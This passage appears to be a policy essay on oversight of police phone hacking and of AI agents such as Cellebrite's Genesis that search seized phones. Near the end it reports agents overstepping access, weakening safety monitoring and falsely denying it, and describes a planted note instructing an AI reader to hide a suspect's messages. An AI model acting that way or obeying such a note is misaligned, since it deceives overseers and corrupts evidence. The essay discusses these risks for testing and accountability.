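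For Inspectie JenV's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2024* (2025), inspectors interviewed staff and followed the work on the control system, which was about four months late despite two new full-time employees. They examined no individual hacking cases. They praised a culture in which people felt free to admit mistakes, but found that staff did not know the legal rules well enough. DIGIT had itself reported breaking into a device other than the one in the order. It discovered the error quickly and investigated the cause, but it had no central register of incidents, and police policy did not yet cover reporting them to the inspectorate.

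Checking an organisation's own controls can be more efficient than checking its cases one by one, provided the controls exist. The inspectors stopped examining individual cases before the police's internal control system was ready. They warned that this would leave a period with limited internal checks and no outside supervision of individual cases, and advised police to consider temporary measures. They expected a first working version of the system by the end of 2025.

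The government has since decided to change the approval rule. In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 11 May, the minister wrote that using only tools approved in advance had proved unrealistic. Under the planned rules, police will submit every tool for testing, but failing a requirement will not automatically rule a tool out. The prosecutor will see which requirements the tool fails and decide whether the evidence needs extra verification.

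This would be an improvement if it ends the practice of declaring tools untestable, because judges and defence lawyers would learn what the testers could not confirm. Approval would also become information about a tool rather than a condition for using it. That makes the trial judge more important, but a government-commissioned evaluation had found hardly any sign in written judgments that judges examine hacking tools. The minister replied that a judge may consider the matter without writing about it. That is possible, but then nobody else can tell whether the judge did so.

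The same evaluation found that hacking produced evidence or leads in 60% of cases. It also questioned whether commercial software was still a last resort when police used it more often than not. The minister answered that "last resort" means police have no non-commercial tool that does the same job, which is usually true. On that reading, the limit doesn't restrict how often police use commercial software.

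### Britain: when the person finds out

The Dutch inspectorate can refer possible breaches to the privacy regulator or, if a prosecutor was involved, to the procurator general at the Supreme Court. It had no reason to do either in 2022. British law goes further and sometimes requires an overseer to tell the person whose data the authorities mishandled.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge. Judicial Commissioners, who work under the commissioner, must approve police hacking warrants in advance, except in urgent cases, when they review the warrants afterwards. The commissioner's inspectors later check how police used the warrants. The same office therefore reviews both the warrant and its use, whereas the Dutch inspectorate cannot review a prosecutor's decision.

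Public authorities must report certain errors to the commissioner. The codes of practice normally give them up to ten working days after they establish that an error has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry delays the report.

The commissioner must inform the person affected if the error is serious and disclosure is in the public interest. An error is serious only if it caused the person significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of human rights alone is not enough. The commissioner must hear from the authority and weigh the effect on the person against risks to matters such as national security and the fight against serious crime. When informing the person, the commissioner must also tell them of their right to apply to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for complaints about surveillance.

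This test works reasonably well for a mistyped internet address that sends police to the wrong house, but much less well for over-collection. If spyware copied a woman's calendar without authority and an officer deleted the copy a week later, she would probably never hear of it, because even if she knew, she would have trouble showing significant harm. The commissioner must publish yearly totals of reported errors, serious errors and people informed, but a low number of serious errors is weak evidence that police tools stayed within their warrants.

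### Making a log hard to rewrite

Cryptography can help with some of these weaknesses. The simplest improvement is to chain the entries of an audit log together. If *H* is a hash function, the program calculates for each entry

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Each hash depends on all the earlier entries, so changing one entry changes every hash from that point on. Police could still rewrite the whole chain if they held the only copy. To prevent this, they would have to send the latest hash to an inspector every day. The hash would reveal nothing about the investigation, but the inspector could use it to detect later changes to the entries it covers. German police could then have answered the hackers who said police logs could be manipulated, at least for entries made before the last hash was sent.

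Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues designed a more ambitious system for American surveillance orders in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). Courts seal many of these orders, and technology companies are often forbidden to tell the customer about them. A judge had proposed a public cover sheet with a few facts about each sealed case. Frankle and his colleagues wanted to let the public check more than those facts without alerting the suspect.

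The design relies on commitments. A commitment, like a sealed envelope in public view, hides its contents but prevents the author from changing them later. A simple version combines the order with a long random number and hashes the result. Without the random number, someone who knew the standard wording of an order could try every possible phone number until the hash matched.

The process runs roughly as follows:

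1. The judge signs an order and publishes a commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can quietly edit, with limited details such as the date when the seal should end.
2. The investigators publish a commitment to the request they send to the company.
3. The company publishes a commitment to its response.
4. The investigators and the company use zero-knowledge proofs to show that what they did is consistent with the order. Such a proof convinces others that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.
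5. When the seal ends, the court can release the order and the random number, and anyone can check them against the original commitment. If the date passes and nothing happens, the public can see that the case is overdue.

Suppose an order covers messages from 1 March to 31 May, and the dates of both the order and the messages are secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show the public that every date in the company's committed response falls within the committed period, without revealing the dates.

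The design also produces statistics without exposing individual judges' figures. A judge with seven orders could split that figure into random-looking numbers that add up to seven and send each number to a different court's server. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the servers combine only these totals. Frankle and his colleagues arranged this calculation to follow the hierarchy of the federal courts, and their tests indicated that it would run efficiently at that scale.

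### What the proofs leave open

In this design, the company keeps its own record of what it handed over, so investigators can't easily hide a request from it. There is no such independent record when police hack a phone directly. With the Dutch commercial tool, the only other party was the vendor, whose own access was one of the things that needed checking.

A commitment also can't show that a log is complete. If the software copies a photograph without logging it, the chain of hashes will still be intact and every proof about the logged items will still be valid. Someone still has to test whether the tool logs everything it does, and secret code and frequent updates make that difficult. For the Dutch police, properly recording the approved tool's identifier would be an easier first step than zero-knowledge proofs.

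Even a complete and accurate log could not prove that a program judged relevance correctly. Suppose an order lets police copy messages about a planned robbery. A log can show that a particular version of the program gave a message a relevance score of 0.91 and copied everything above 0.80. A zero-knowledge proof could show the same thing without revealing the message. Both would still be valid if the message was about a film the suspect had seen. Somebody has to read the message to find that mistake, and finding relevant messages the program missed requires reading a sample of what it rejected, most of which the police had no right to see.

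## AI agents that search seized phones

Since March 2026, police have been able to type a question about a seized phone in ordinary language and have an AI agent search for the answer. The product, Genesis, is made by Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools many police forces already use to unlock and copy phones. In June, Cellebrite added a setting called Warrant-Bound Search, which it says keeps the agent within the terms of the court's order. The claims about how well Genesis performs come from Cellebrite and its customers.

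### Questions in plain language

Cellebrite (2026) announced early access to Genesis in March and promised that any investigator could master the program "in minutes". An investigator uploads the evidence in a case, which might include a full copy of a phone, phone company records, documents, videos and recorded calls, and asks a question. Genesis then searches the material and writes an answer with links to the items it relied on. Cellebrite's product page lists more than 40 file types and more than 120 languages. Investigators can also let Genesis decide when to use Deep Investigator, a function that examines the raw databases of apps that forensic software does not yet support.

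More than 800 people at about 300 agencies had tried Genesis by June, when Cellebrite released it to state and local governments in North America. In August, Cellebrite said Genesis was also available in Australia and Britain, and to companies that investigate their own staff.

Some customers report impressive results. A sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, uploaded data from three devices in a child exploitation case, and within 15 minutes Genesis had flagged 16 victims nobody had identified. The office thought this would have taken two weeks by hand. Another agency used Genesis to search three months of phone calls by five prison inmates. It found three minutes of talk about where illegal guns were, and police seized more than 200.

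These stories are weak evidence of accuracy, because a company chooses which customers to quote. In October, Cellebrite reported that investigators at a sheriff's office in the southeastern United States were finding nearly eight times more relevant items with Genesis. If all of those items were relevant, the office's earlier reviews had been finding only about one in eight of them. But Genesis may also apply a looser standard of relevance than human reviewers do. The figure also doesn't measure how many items a warrant would have covered. Several of the other successes involved jail calls, which American police can usually listen to without a warrant because jails warn inmates that they record the calls.

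Genesis may also change who sorts the data. According to Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones*, investigators typically used to send a phone to a laboratory, where an expert picked out data based on the warrant and sent it back. Ashely Hernandez, a product manager at Cellebrite, told the magazine that the company's AI tools would let investigators work directly with the data without waiting for the expert. That saves time but removes the separation between sorting and investigating that the magistrate in the baseball case ordered. If nobody else sorts the data first, the software has to limit the investigator to the data the warrant covers.

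### One month and one crime

Cellebrite promised in June that with Warrant-Bound Search "the AI stays inside what the law allows on every case". Justin Tolman, a Cellebrite product manager, wrote in an October article for the company that the setting limits the analysis to what the warrant permits, and that no prompt could reliably do this in a public chatbot. His comparison suggests that the setting is more than an instruction to the model, but his description fits several designs that protect a suspect to very different degrees.

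| Design | What the model can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Police upload only the data within the warrant | Only that data | Somebody has to select it correctly first |
| The system holds the whole phone but gives the agent only permitted items | Only permitted items, though other software may already have transcribed and indexed the rest | A faulty filter or a wrong date lets items through |
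| The model reads everything, and software removes results outside the warrant | The whole phone | An answer can draw on items it does not cite |
| The model reads everything, with an instruction to ignore what the warrant does not cover | The whole phone | The model may not follow the instruction |

Suppose a warrant covers messages from June about the sale of stolen bicycles. In March the suspect told a friend that he calls stolen bikes "ponies". On 9 June he wrote to someone else, "Two ponies left, 150 each." If the model has read the whole phone, it can tell the investigator that he was offering two stolen bikes. The answer links to the June message and so appears to respect the warrant, but the model used the March message to interpret it. Kerr's test for data scans is based on what a search exposes to people "expressly or implicitly", and this search implicitly exposed the March message,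 which the judge did not let police read.

If the software withholds the March message from the model, the agent may read the June message as a remark about horses and skip it. Police lose some evidence this way, as they do under any limit. An investigator who became suspicious of the mention of ponies for another reason could ask the judge for earlier messages.

The limit to one crime is harder to apply. In June the suspect also wrote about buying cannabis and about his sister's divorce. A date filter lets these messages through, and no program can identify them as irrelevant without reading them. The best a developer can do is use two programs. The first would read everything from June and pass on only the messages about bicycle sales to the second, the agent that answers the investigator's questions. This would resemble the independent screening that Germany's Constitutional Court required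 for intimate data. It would work only if someone other than the investigator controlled the first program, which would still make mistakes.

Anyone with access to Genesis could learn much about the setting without seeing the code. A tester could put an invented word on a test phone, explain its meaning in a March message, use it in a June message, restrict the search to June and ask what the word means. A correct explanation would show that the March message reached the model. A wrong one would prove less, since the model might have read the explanation without using it. The tester should therefore try many words and many ways of asking. Cellebrite offers a free trial, and a court could reasonably expect police to run such a test before relying on the setting.

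### When is a message from June?

Even a date limit works only if the dates are reliable. Many apps record a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, while Apple's software often counts from the start of 2001. If a program mistakes the second kind for the first, a message from June 2026 appears to come from 1995, and a filter for 2026 excludes it. Forensic software handles well-known apps correctly, but Deep Investigator is for apps that are new or poorly understood, where such mistakes are more likely. Some records have no date at all, so somebody must decide whether the agent may read them.

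Police could limit the dates without relying on Warrant-Bound Search by uploading only the June data, because Genesis answers only from the evidence they upload. MOBILedit's *Specific selection*, part of the manual for a rival forensic tool, describes how to filter data by time, contact, text or location when extracting or importing it. But SWGDE's *Considerations for Required Minimization of Digital Evidence Seizure*, from a group that writes standards for digital forensics, advises applying such limits after copying the phone, because a narrower copy could leave out valuable data that the warrant covers.

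These positions are compatible, because an examiner could copy the whole phone, lock the copy away and give investigators a case file with only the June data. The file would have to keep the original dates and sources. Tolman warns that examiners lose this information when they turn phone data into plain text for a public chatbot.

This arrangement would also remove the temptation to leave the limits off. Cellebrite says investigators "can" set them, which suggests Genesis also runs without them. Carnivore and Israel's police spyware had the same weakness.

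### A setting can be no narrower than the warrant

Ward reported in *AI tool that summarizes evidence from cracked phones* (2025) that nobody had yet challenged evidence found with the generative AI that Cellebrite had added to an older product. But rulings on ordinary phone searches still determine much of what Warrant-Bound Search can achieve.

Granick discusses several rulings on phone warrants. In *People v. Carson* (2025), the Michigan Supreme Court considered a warrant for "any and all data" on a phone and held that its mention of the crimes under investigation did not meaningfully limit the search. If an investigator entered the terms of such a warrant into Genesis, the agent would search the whole phone. In *Taylor v. State* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a warrant that let police search for all data "pertinent to the criminal investigation". Asking the agent for anything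 useful to the case is about as broad, and Cellebrite encourages investigators to ask "broader investigative questions".

In *People v. Hughes*, Michigan police seized a phone in a drug case and then searched its data for evidence of an armed robbery. The state's supreme court held that the drug warrant did not allow the second search. An agent like Genesis makes this mistake easier to repeat, because officers who once had to plan a new search for a new crime now only have to type another question.

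Federal courts have been more permissive. The Fourth Circuit held in *United States v. Williams* (2010) that a valid computer warrant implicitly lets officers open every file and at least glance at its contents. Under that rule, it is hard to object that an agent read too much of a phone, so the dispute moves to what the agent showed the investigator. Ward cites a Fifth Circuit decision that barred police from searching a suspect's photographs, but the full court reversed it in 2022.

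Police sometimes search phones without a warrant. *Mobile Device Forensic Tools*, a publication on Stanford Law School's website, estimates that some 2,000 American police agencies use such tools, often after the phone's owner has agreed to a search. The owner may not know that police can then copy everything on the phone. In such a case, there are no judge's limits to enter into Genesis, but officers could write down what the owner agreed to and apply that.

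### Granick's objections

In 2025, while still at the ACLU, Granick criticised Guardian, the older Cellebrite product. Cellebrite had publicised a pilot in Susquehanna Township, Pennsylvania, where a detective said the AI had helped link a series of parcel thefts from porches to an international crime ring. Granick told Ward that police who have no reason to suspect a ring may not "fish through the data on a hunch".

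Whether police did so in that case depends on the warrant and on what they asked the AI to do. The detective said that the AI had translated and summarised chats between the suspects. If the warrant covered those chats, an officer who read them herself would also have discovered the ring, and the plain view rule might have let her use what she saw. But if the software had searched the rest of the phone for evidence of the thief's other crimes, that would have been the kind of search that general warrants once allowed.

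Granick also told 404 Media, in *Cellebrite Is Using AI to Summarize Chat Logs and Audio*, that AI results are not transparent, that often nobody can trace a conclusion to its source, and that AI systems invent things. Genesis partly addresses this by linking each answer to its sources. The links make it easy to catch a made-up message. They are less helpful if the model left out the next message, in which the suspect said he was joking, and they can't lead anyone to an item the agent never found. Peter Sommer, a forensic expert who knows Cellebrite's technology, told Computer Weekly that people must always check the original data manually.

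Cellebrite and its customers agree that people must check the results. The director of a prosecutor's laboratory in New Jersey said his team "still validates everything". But investigators have to read an item to validate it, even if it falls outside the warrant, so validation protects the court from false evidence but does not protect the suspect's privacy. Investigators may also grow careless if the tool is usually right, as staff who review passenger matches might.

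### Search protocols, query logs and leftover data

Granick's 2026 paper proposes that courts supervise the search itself, through a search protocol, a query log or something similar. A search protocol is a plan, made before the search, for how police will look for the evidence. For Genesis, it could specify which data police will upload, who selects the data, what kinds of questions investigators may ask and what happens if the agent finds evidence of another crime. Kerr would object that a judge cannot know in advance which questions are reasonable. That objection has some force for the wording of individual questions, but a judge can easily decide in advance who selects the June data.

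A query log records the searches that investigators run. In August, Cellebrite said that Genesis logs "every query and action" with the user's identity and the time. If so, Genesis keeps a much better record of what its users do than Carnivore, the FBI's former internet surveillance system, did.

The query in a keyword search describes nearly everything the search does, but a question put to an agent only starts the search. If an investigator asked, "Who was he selling to?", the agent could run forty searches, open 900 messages and name five people. A log of the question would show that the investigator had stayed within the warrant, but not whether the agent had. A useful log would also have to include the agent's own searches, the items it opened, the limits in force at the time and the version of the model. Cellebrite's phrase "every action" may cover all of this, and a judge could find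 out by asking for a sample log. The judge should also ask who can open the log, because Israeli police had a detailed one that only their supplier could read.

Granick wants police to return or delete everything once a case is over, except contraband. Until then, she argues, they should not search the data for evidence of other crimes, at least without a new warrant, and courts should not admit leftover data as evidence of those crimes. In *State v. Serrano* (2023), which she cites, a court went further and held that irrelevant information from a lawful phone search could not justify a second warrant. Under that ruling, police who came across the cannabis messages while looking for bicycles could not use them to get another warrant.

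Agents make leftover data more valuable, which gives police a stronger reason to keep it. Cellebrite advertises Genesis as a way to re-examine the evidence in old cases for overlooked patterns and new leads. Genesis keeps each case separate, but Cellebrite also sells Pathfinder, which looks for connections between cases. Searching an old phone again might solve a murder, but police could also use a much better model in 2036 to search a phone seized over a minor theft in 2026. Granick's rule would prevent this by requiring police to delete the data. A weaker rule might let police keep a sealed copy and require them to persuade a judge before anyone opened it. That would preserve evidence for some cold cases, but it would work only if the copy stayed sealed until a judge approved.

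### Fewer people reading private messages

Granick does not want police to go back to reading phones by hand. An officer who opens files one by one is bound to see private things unrelated to the crime and will probably miss evidence. The ACLU has argued that forensic tools can reduce rummaging, limit what officers see and make searches easier to audit, if courts regulate them properly. Some technical experts Granick cites think the tools are too powerful for police to have at all.

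Software has already narrowed some searches. In *Commonwealth v. Green*, a Pennsylvania case, a warrant allowed police to take every computer in a home. The crime had involved a file-sharing program called uTorrent, so officers checked the computers on the spot with a forensic tool and took only those that had uTorrent.

The prison calls are a good example of how an agent can help. A detective who listened to three months of calls by five inmates would have heard them talk to their partners, parents and children. If Genesis worked as described, she had to hear only three minutes and could finish much sooner, which matters when a child is in danger or an innocent suspect is waiting in jail.

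The privacy gain could disappear if the tool makes searches so cheap that police do many more of them. A force that once sent only the phones in serious cases to its laboratory might start to use the tool on every phone it seizes. Cellebrite sells an organisation-wide annual subscription with unlimited users, but Genesis draws on a shared pool of credits to process evidence and answer questions, which puts some limit on how often police use it. A better measure of the effect on privacy would include both the number of people whose data police search in a year and the number of out-of-scope messages officers read on each phone.

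### Measuring what the agent misses

In large lawsuits, lawyers have long used software to find relevant documents and withhold legally privileged ones, such as letters to a company's lawyers. To test the software, they have people label a set of documents, then calculate its recall and precision against those labels. A fair test also measures human reviewers against the same labels, because people disagree about relevance too. Courts could require similar tests for police tools.

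Good results in lawsuits would be weak evidence that these tools work well on phones. Business emails are mostly written in full sentences, whereas a phone holds slang, voice messages, jokes and screenshots. In a lawsuit, a company's own lawyers usually search its documents, and the other side can dispute their method during the case. A suspect may not learn how police searched her phone until months later, if at all. Relevance in American civil cases is also broader than the scope of a warrant. The bicycle thief's debts might be relevant to a lawsuit about his business, but the warrant would not cover them.

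Mistakes about privilege also have different consequences in civil lawsuits and police searches. In an American civil lawsuit, a company that accidentally hands over a privileged letter can ask for it back, and its opponent generally must stop using it. If an agent shows a detective what a suspect told his lawyer about his defence, she can delete the message but will still know what it said.

Research on AI agents in forensics is at an early stage. In *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026) gave ChatGPT several forensic tasks and compared its answers with those of researchers in their laboratory. One task was to find malicious software in memory copies from 20 computers, half of them infected. ChatGPT wrote a 15-page report that marked several harmless system processes as malicious. When asked to use incomplete data to reconstruct what someone had done on an Android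 phone, it filled the gaps with activities that had not happened, whereas the human examiner marked where data was missing.

This is weak evidence about Genesis. The prompts were basic, the researchers judged the answers by hand, and twenty cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The tasks also did not include sorting messages by relevance. But the invented activities are relevant to date limits, because an agent allowed to read only data from June cannot see what happened before or after. A tester should check whether its answers note the missing information or make it up.

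Recall is hard to measure on a real phone. The tool in the earlier example rejected 197,624 of the phone's 200,000 items, including 20 of the 400 responsive ones. If an inspector reads a random sample of 3,000 rejected items, there is about a three in four chance that it will contain none of the 20. In that case, the inspector could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 rejected items were responsive, which allows for nearly 200 missed items and a recall as low as 66%. The inspector would also have to read 3,000 private items to get this estimate.

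A narrow warrant makes the test much easier. If the 200,000 items are spread over four years, an average month has about 4,200. An independent examiner who spent 30 seconds on each rejected item from June could read them all in less than a week and would know what the agent had missed. Police could do this for a few phones a year. Otherwise, they could use test phones filled with invented messages or phones donated by volunteers, where nobody's rights are at stake.

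An open-source tool would also help, because outsiders could repeat the tests and see why the tool failed. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes a research project that is developing RIME, an open-source tool for extracting and analysing phone data. The researchers use it to explore how to build privacy protections into such software.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

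An agent can also fail by doing things that nobody authorised. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of such incidents, including an agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. According to ABC News, OpenAI also described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

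Genesis has less opportunity to go wrong in these ways. Cellebrite says it runs in an isolated area for each customer, does not search the internet, does not alter the evidence and uses only what investigators have uploaded to the case. An agent that really has no internet access can't break into a government portal. But Guardian Investigate, another Cellebrite tool, can search the web for names, photographs and addresses linked to a phone's owner, as a company representative demonstrated to Computer Weekly.

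Isolation doesn't keep an agent within the warrant, because the same case file may contain data that the warrant excludes. An agent could read four years of messages without contacting any other computer, either because it treats a broad question as permission to look everywhere or because an investigator asked a reasonable question that the June data could not answer. The OpenAI cases are a reason not to rely on an agent to stop at a limit when the software could deny it access. The OpenAI cases are also a reason to record what the agent did with separate software that it cannot change, since the agent's own account may be false.

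A seized phone also contains text by people who may want to deceive the police. A suspect could save a note telling any AI that reads it to treat his messages with a certain contact as family matters and leave them out. A human detective would regard such a note as a clue, but language models sometimes follow instructions in the documents they read. Testers should therefore put a few such notes on their test phones and see what the agent does.

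### Evidence that helps the suspect

Some forensic examiners think narrow searches are a danger to justice. DFIR Philosophy's *The case against limited scope warrants* (2026), a blog post by a practitioner, argues that such searches leave the analysis incomplete. If investigators look only at pictures because the case is about pictures, they may overlook a message or system record that undermines the charge. A defence expert with the whole phone may then find it and embarrass the investigators in court.

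The blogger reports a worse problem from recent cases. When the defence asked for all the data police had collected, it was told that police had analysed only a limited part and that it could have only that part. As in the German alibi example, a rule meant to protect the suspect was working against him.

The same thing could happen with Warrant-Bound Search. Suppose the bicycle suspect had bought the ponies legally in May and still has the receipts on his phone. An agent allowed to read only data from June will not find them, yet its answer may look complete with a link to every source. This is a reason to let the defence, rather than the police, read the whole copy. If the phone is his, he has no privacy interest in keeping its contents from his own lawyer, who could run Genesis or a similar tool on the full copy with no date limit.

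The phone may instead belong to a victim or a witness, who has good reason not to want the defendant's expert to read all of it. A judge could then let an independent examiner search the full copy for specific items the defence requests, such as receipts from May, and hand over only those. The examiner could use an agent too, and would face the same question about what the agent had missed.
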